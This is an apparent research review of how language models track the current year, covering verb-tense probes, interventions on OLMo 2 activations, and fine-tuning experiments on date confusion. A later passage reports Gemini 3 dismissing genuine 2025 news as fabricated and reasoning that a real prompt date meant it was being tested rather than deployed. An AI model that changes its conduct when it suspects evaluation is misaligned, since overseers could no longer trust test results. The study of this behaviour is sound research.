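The first measure uses an unfinished sentence, "In [year] there". A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were" and "In 2040 there" with "will". For each year in a range such as 1950 to 2050, van Adrichem and colleagues compared the combined probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". They grouped present and future verbs because "In 2025 there is" could go on to describe a scheduled election. The associative current year is the first year for which the present and future verbs are together more likely than the past ones.

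The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. It is measured as the average of the model's most likely answers to ten prompts.

In 13 base models, the associative year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was too early in eight and too late in one. Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method was off by 2.71 years. The verb test is clearly better at estimating the reported cutoff, though the comparison is a little unfair because the perplexity method is meant to find effective cutoffs.

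The result is less reliable when the prompt includes a month as well as a year. Adding the month lowered the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, but moved the switch for OLMo2-7B from 2024 to January 2029, five years after its cutoff.

OLMo 2 is a family of open models with public training data, so van Adrichem and colleagues could check where the associative year comes from. The models are pretrained in two stages, first on a large general web collection and then on a smaller, curated one. Between the stages, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1B model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7B. The researchers then counted how often the exact words "In [year] there" preceded each verb in samples of the training data. In these counts, the switch moved from 2020 to 2024. The counts therefore give nearly the same answer as the models, even though they contain no estimate of the current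 date. The associative year may reflect only how people write about years before and after the present.

The declarative year developed differently during training. Before fine-tuning, the ten prompts produced scattered answers. OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011 at the end of pretraining, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts and was about ten times as confident.

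Fine-tuning taught the model to follow instructions and also showed it new text with years in it. To separate these two effects, van Adrichem and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The model then answered 2021 every time, so learning to follow instructions was enough to make its answers agree. When they instead added 200 to the years in the data, the model answered 2223. The examples largely determine which year a model gives, and a developer could change that year without teaching the model anything about recent events.

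### A direction that controls tense

Van Adrichem and colleagues also looked for the part of OLMo2-7B's activations that determines the verb. Their method, an interchange intervention, goes beyond a linear probe because it changes the activations and checks whether the output changes too. Suppose the model reads "In 1960, there" and, separately, "In 2040, there". At one layer and one token, the intervention replaces

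*h* with *h* + (*v*·*h*′ − *v*·*h*)*v*,

where *h* is the list of activations from the 1960 sentence, *h*′ is the list from the 2040 sentence and *v* is a direction of length 1. This copies a single quantity, the position along *v*, and leaves everything else about the 1960 sentence alone. If *v* carries what the model uses to choose a tense, the model should now expect "will" instead of "was".

The researchers trained *v* on 20,480 pairs of sentences with years from 1000 to 4000 and tested it on 1,024 new pairs. They kept only years for which the model already chose the expected tense. They found a direction that worked at the last token of the year from layer 4 to layer 22. A random direction succeeded in only 14% of pairs, which is the share in which the verb was not supposed to change. The same training produced no working direction in a model with random weights.

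This is strong evidence that the model uses the information to choose a verb, but weaker evidence that the information is a date. Van Adrichem and colleagues also copied the value from numbers in sums, such as the 1789 in "999 − 1 + 1789 is". The copied value controlled the tense in over 90% of cases in five early layers, but the success rate fell to 35% by layer 20. The direction therefore seems to carry something about four-digit numbers in general in the early layers, and to become more specific to years in later ones.

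The declarative year had no comparable location. The researchers switched off parts of the model while it answered questions about the date, and the parts that affected its answers varied with the wording. Often the most influential position was the first token, even if that token had nothing to do with time.

### Changing the year

If a model had one consistent present, telling it a new date should change both the year it gives as current and the tense of its verbs. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's text, that set the current year to each year from 1900 to 2250, for 351 targets in all. A version of OLMo2-1B whose fine-tuning had included such a prompt gave the target as the current year 94.6% of the time, but its associative year matched the target only 1.7% of the time.

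When the target was 2058, for example, the model answered 2058 but began to favour present and future verbs at 2030. Its associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 for every target. The 1.7% is about six matches, and some of those are bound to occur when the target falls within that range.

The table shows how often each measure matched the target in models with no special training for the task. Larger models do better, though not consistently.

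| Model | Declarative year matches | Associative year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

These figures count only exact matches, so a switch that comes one year late counts as a failure. Even so, 53.3% is too high to come from a fixed associative year, so Qwen3.5-27B must be using the date in the prompt to choose its verbs for many targets. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the largest Gemma model does worse than the two smaller ones in the table. Much larger models might still pass.

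Training on shifted years moved the associative year somewhat further than prompting did, but it reached the target in only one of eight models. The researchers also edited the 1B model's weights directly. Edits aimed at the verbs brought the associative year within six years of all eight targets, while the declarative year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the declarative year had the opposite result.

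These failures help explain why a declared date in FinDendro could change a model's statements about its knowledge without changing what it could recall. A prompt can easily change the year a model gives, but other behaviour that depends on time may not change to match.

### Tests with events

These results all concern years written in the prompt, whereas Price et al. asked about events. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran two smaller tests with events, each on the 1B and 7B OLMo 2 models before and after fine-tuning.

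In one test, they replaced the year with one of 29 events from 2010 to 2028, as in "During the Edward Snowden NSA surveillance revelations, there". The models used mostly past verbs even for the 2026 Winter Olympics and the 2028 Summer Olympics, and fine-tuning made this tendency stronger. If a model recalled when each event took place and compared that with its present, it should have switched to the present or future tense for events after 2023.

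This seems to contradict the claim that models can distinguish future events, but the wording may partly explain it. People usually use "During the …, there" to begin an account of something that has already happened, so the phrase may make the past tense more likely whatever the event. This explanation is inferred from the wording. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test it, but they could by putting the same events into a frame that suits either tense.

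Some of the event descriptions are also ambiguous. Los Angeles hosted the Summer Olympics in 1932 and 1984, so "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there" can correctly continue with "were". The phrase for the 2024 US election, "During the US presidential election campaign won by Trump, there", is identical to the one for 2016. Only seven of the 29 events come after 2023, so the ambiguity of these two matters. The joint World Cup in the United States, Canada and Mexico is less ambiguous, and the models favoured the past tense there too.

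The other test asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics. Each answer implies a range of possible presents. "PyeongChang", for example, would be right from 2018 to 2021. With three phrasings of each question, the base models gave the answer current at their cutoff 4% of the time, a real but older answer 81% of the time, and an invalid one 15% of the time. The fine-tuned models declined to answer 54% of the questions, but the answers they did give were closer to the cutoff.

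Base models prefer the older winner, perhaps because it has had more years to accumulate mentions in the training data. A model with this preference could still know about the newer winner. The result therefore shows that the model's recall of events isn't organised around a single present, but not that the model would fail to tell a past event from a future one.

Neither test contradicts the 90% accuracy that Price et al. reported, because a probe can recover information that has little effect on a model's next word. Both tests also used small models, and each measured only one kind of output. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a model automatically dates an event, compares it with the present and generates text accordingly.

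### When the present looks like fiction

Deployed models have made a different mistake, which is to treat something as fake because it is later than their training data. The best-known example is from November 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), the model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it repeatedly answered that the year was 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles and screenshots of search results from 2025, it called them fabricated and pointed to supposed signs of AI manipulation. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the headlines and accepted the date.

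A missing search tool doesn't explain every case. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a user described asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but according to a summary of the model's reasoning, it treated that date as part of a fictional scenario and GPT-5 as an invented model.

*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes similar reasoning that another user was seeing by February 2026 with search turned on. When asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3 Pro gave the correct name, but its reasoning had described the search results as satire or an alternate reality. On another question, its reasoning treated the 2026 date in its prompt as further evidence that it was being tested. The user found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

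Gemini correctly treated these events as future in the sense that past/future tests use, but it wrongly assumed that no time had passed since its training data ended. A test that scores only the label "future" would not detect this mistake.

Gemini sometimes treated recent material as a sign that it was being tested rather than deployed, which complicates the safety concern behind Price et al.'s work.

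Van Adrichem and colleagues cite an example of the reverse mistake. In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison reported that Google's Nano Banana model placed December 2024 in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

### Measuring date confusion

These reports show that the behaviour happens, but not how common it is, because users tend to post the strangest conversations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied it more systematically in a June 2026 post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. They gave models 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. Another model checked whether the reasoning or the answer expressed doubt that it was 2026. The score is the share of responses that expressed such doubt, so it can include responses with good summaries.

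Gemini 3 Flash showed this date confusion after its normal fine-tuning, while Olmo 3, a newer relative of OLMo 2, did not. To find out whether the cause was Gemini's pretraining or its fine-tuning, the team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data, using responses from different models.

The date confusion remained with responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with the responses Olmo had originally learned from, which came from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The contrast also held with responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The pretrained model and the prompts were the same each time, so a lack of knowledge about 2026 can't be the whole cause. When the Gemini and Olmo responses were mixed at random, date confusion rose steadily with the share from Gemini.

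The team then looked at the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date. The table shows the results of changing only the responses to those prompts, or leaving the prompts out.

| The 734 prompts with dates | All other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini responses | Olmo responses | Appears |
| Olmo responses | Gemini responses | Largely disappears |
| Left out | Gemini responses | Remains |
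| Left out | Olmo responses | Stays absent |

Changing the responses to about 7% of the prompts was therefore enough to produce or remove the behaviour, but deleting those prompts did almost nothing. Google DeepMind suggest that the behaviour fits the rest of Gemini's responses well enough to return without direct examples. The Olmo responses may work better than deletion because they show the model how to handle a recent date without doubting it. Similarly, in van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments, removing all years from the fine-tuning data left the model with a fixed year, while changing those years gave it a new one.

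General suspicion does not seem to be the main source of date confusion. The researchers also swapped the responses to 2,327 prompts where either response mentioned a possible simulation, and this changed it no more than they would expect from swapping that many responses.

### Newer models

The newest Gemini model in this experiment, 3.1 Pro, still showed date confusion. Google released it in February 2026 with a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2025, according to *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026). That gap of more than a year makes a wrong guess about the year more likely. However, the cutoff usually describes pretraining data, and developers can include later material in post-training.

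There is less evidence about other companies' models. In March 2026, Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* asked six models a question about the current year. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 2025, while Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5 answered that they couldn't know. A reader of the Google DeepMind post tried a few prompts on open models and found that Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 expressed doubt about the date, but not much more than Qwen3.5-27B did. Both checks are too small to give a rate for any model.

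No one appears to have published measurements of date confusion in Gemini models released after 3.1 Pro, so it is unclear whether Google has fixed the problem. Researchers could check whether the newer models still doubt the date by repeating the 800-prompt test, ideally running it both with and without search and scoring the summaries separately from the reasoning.
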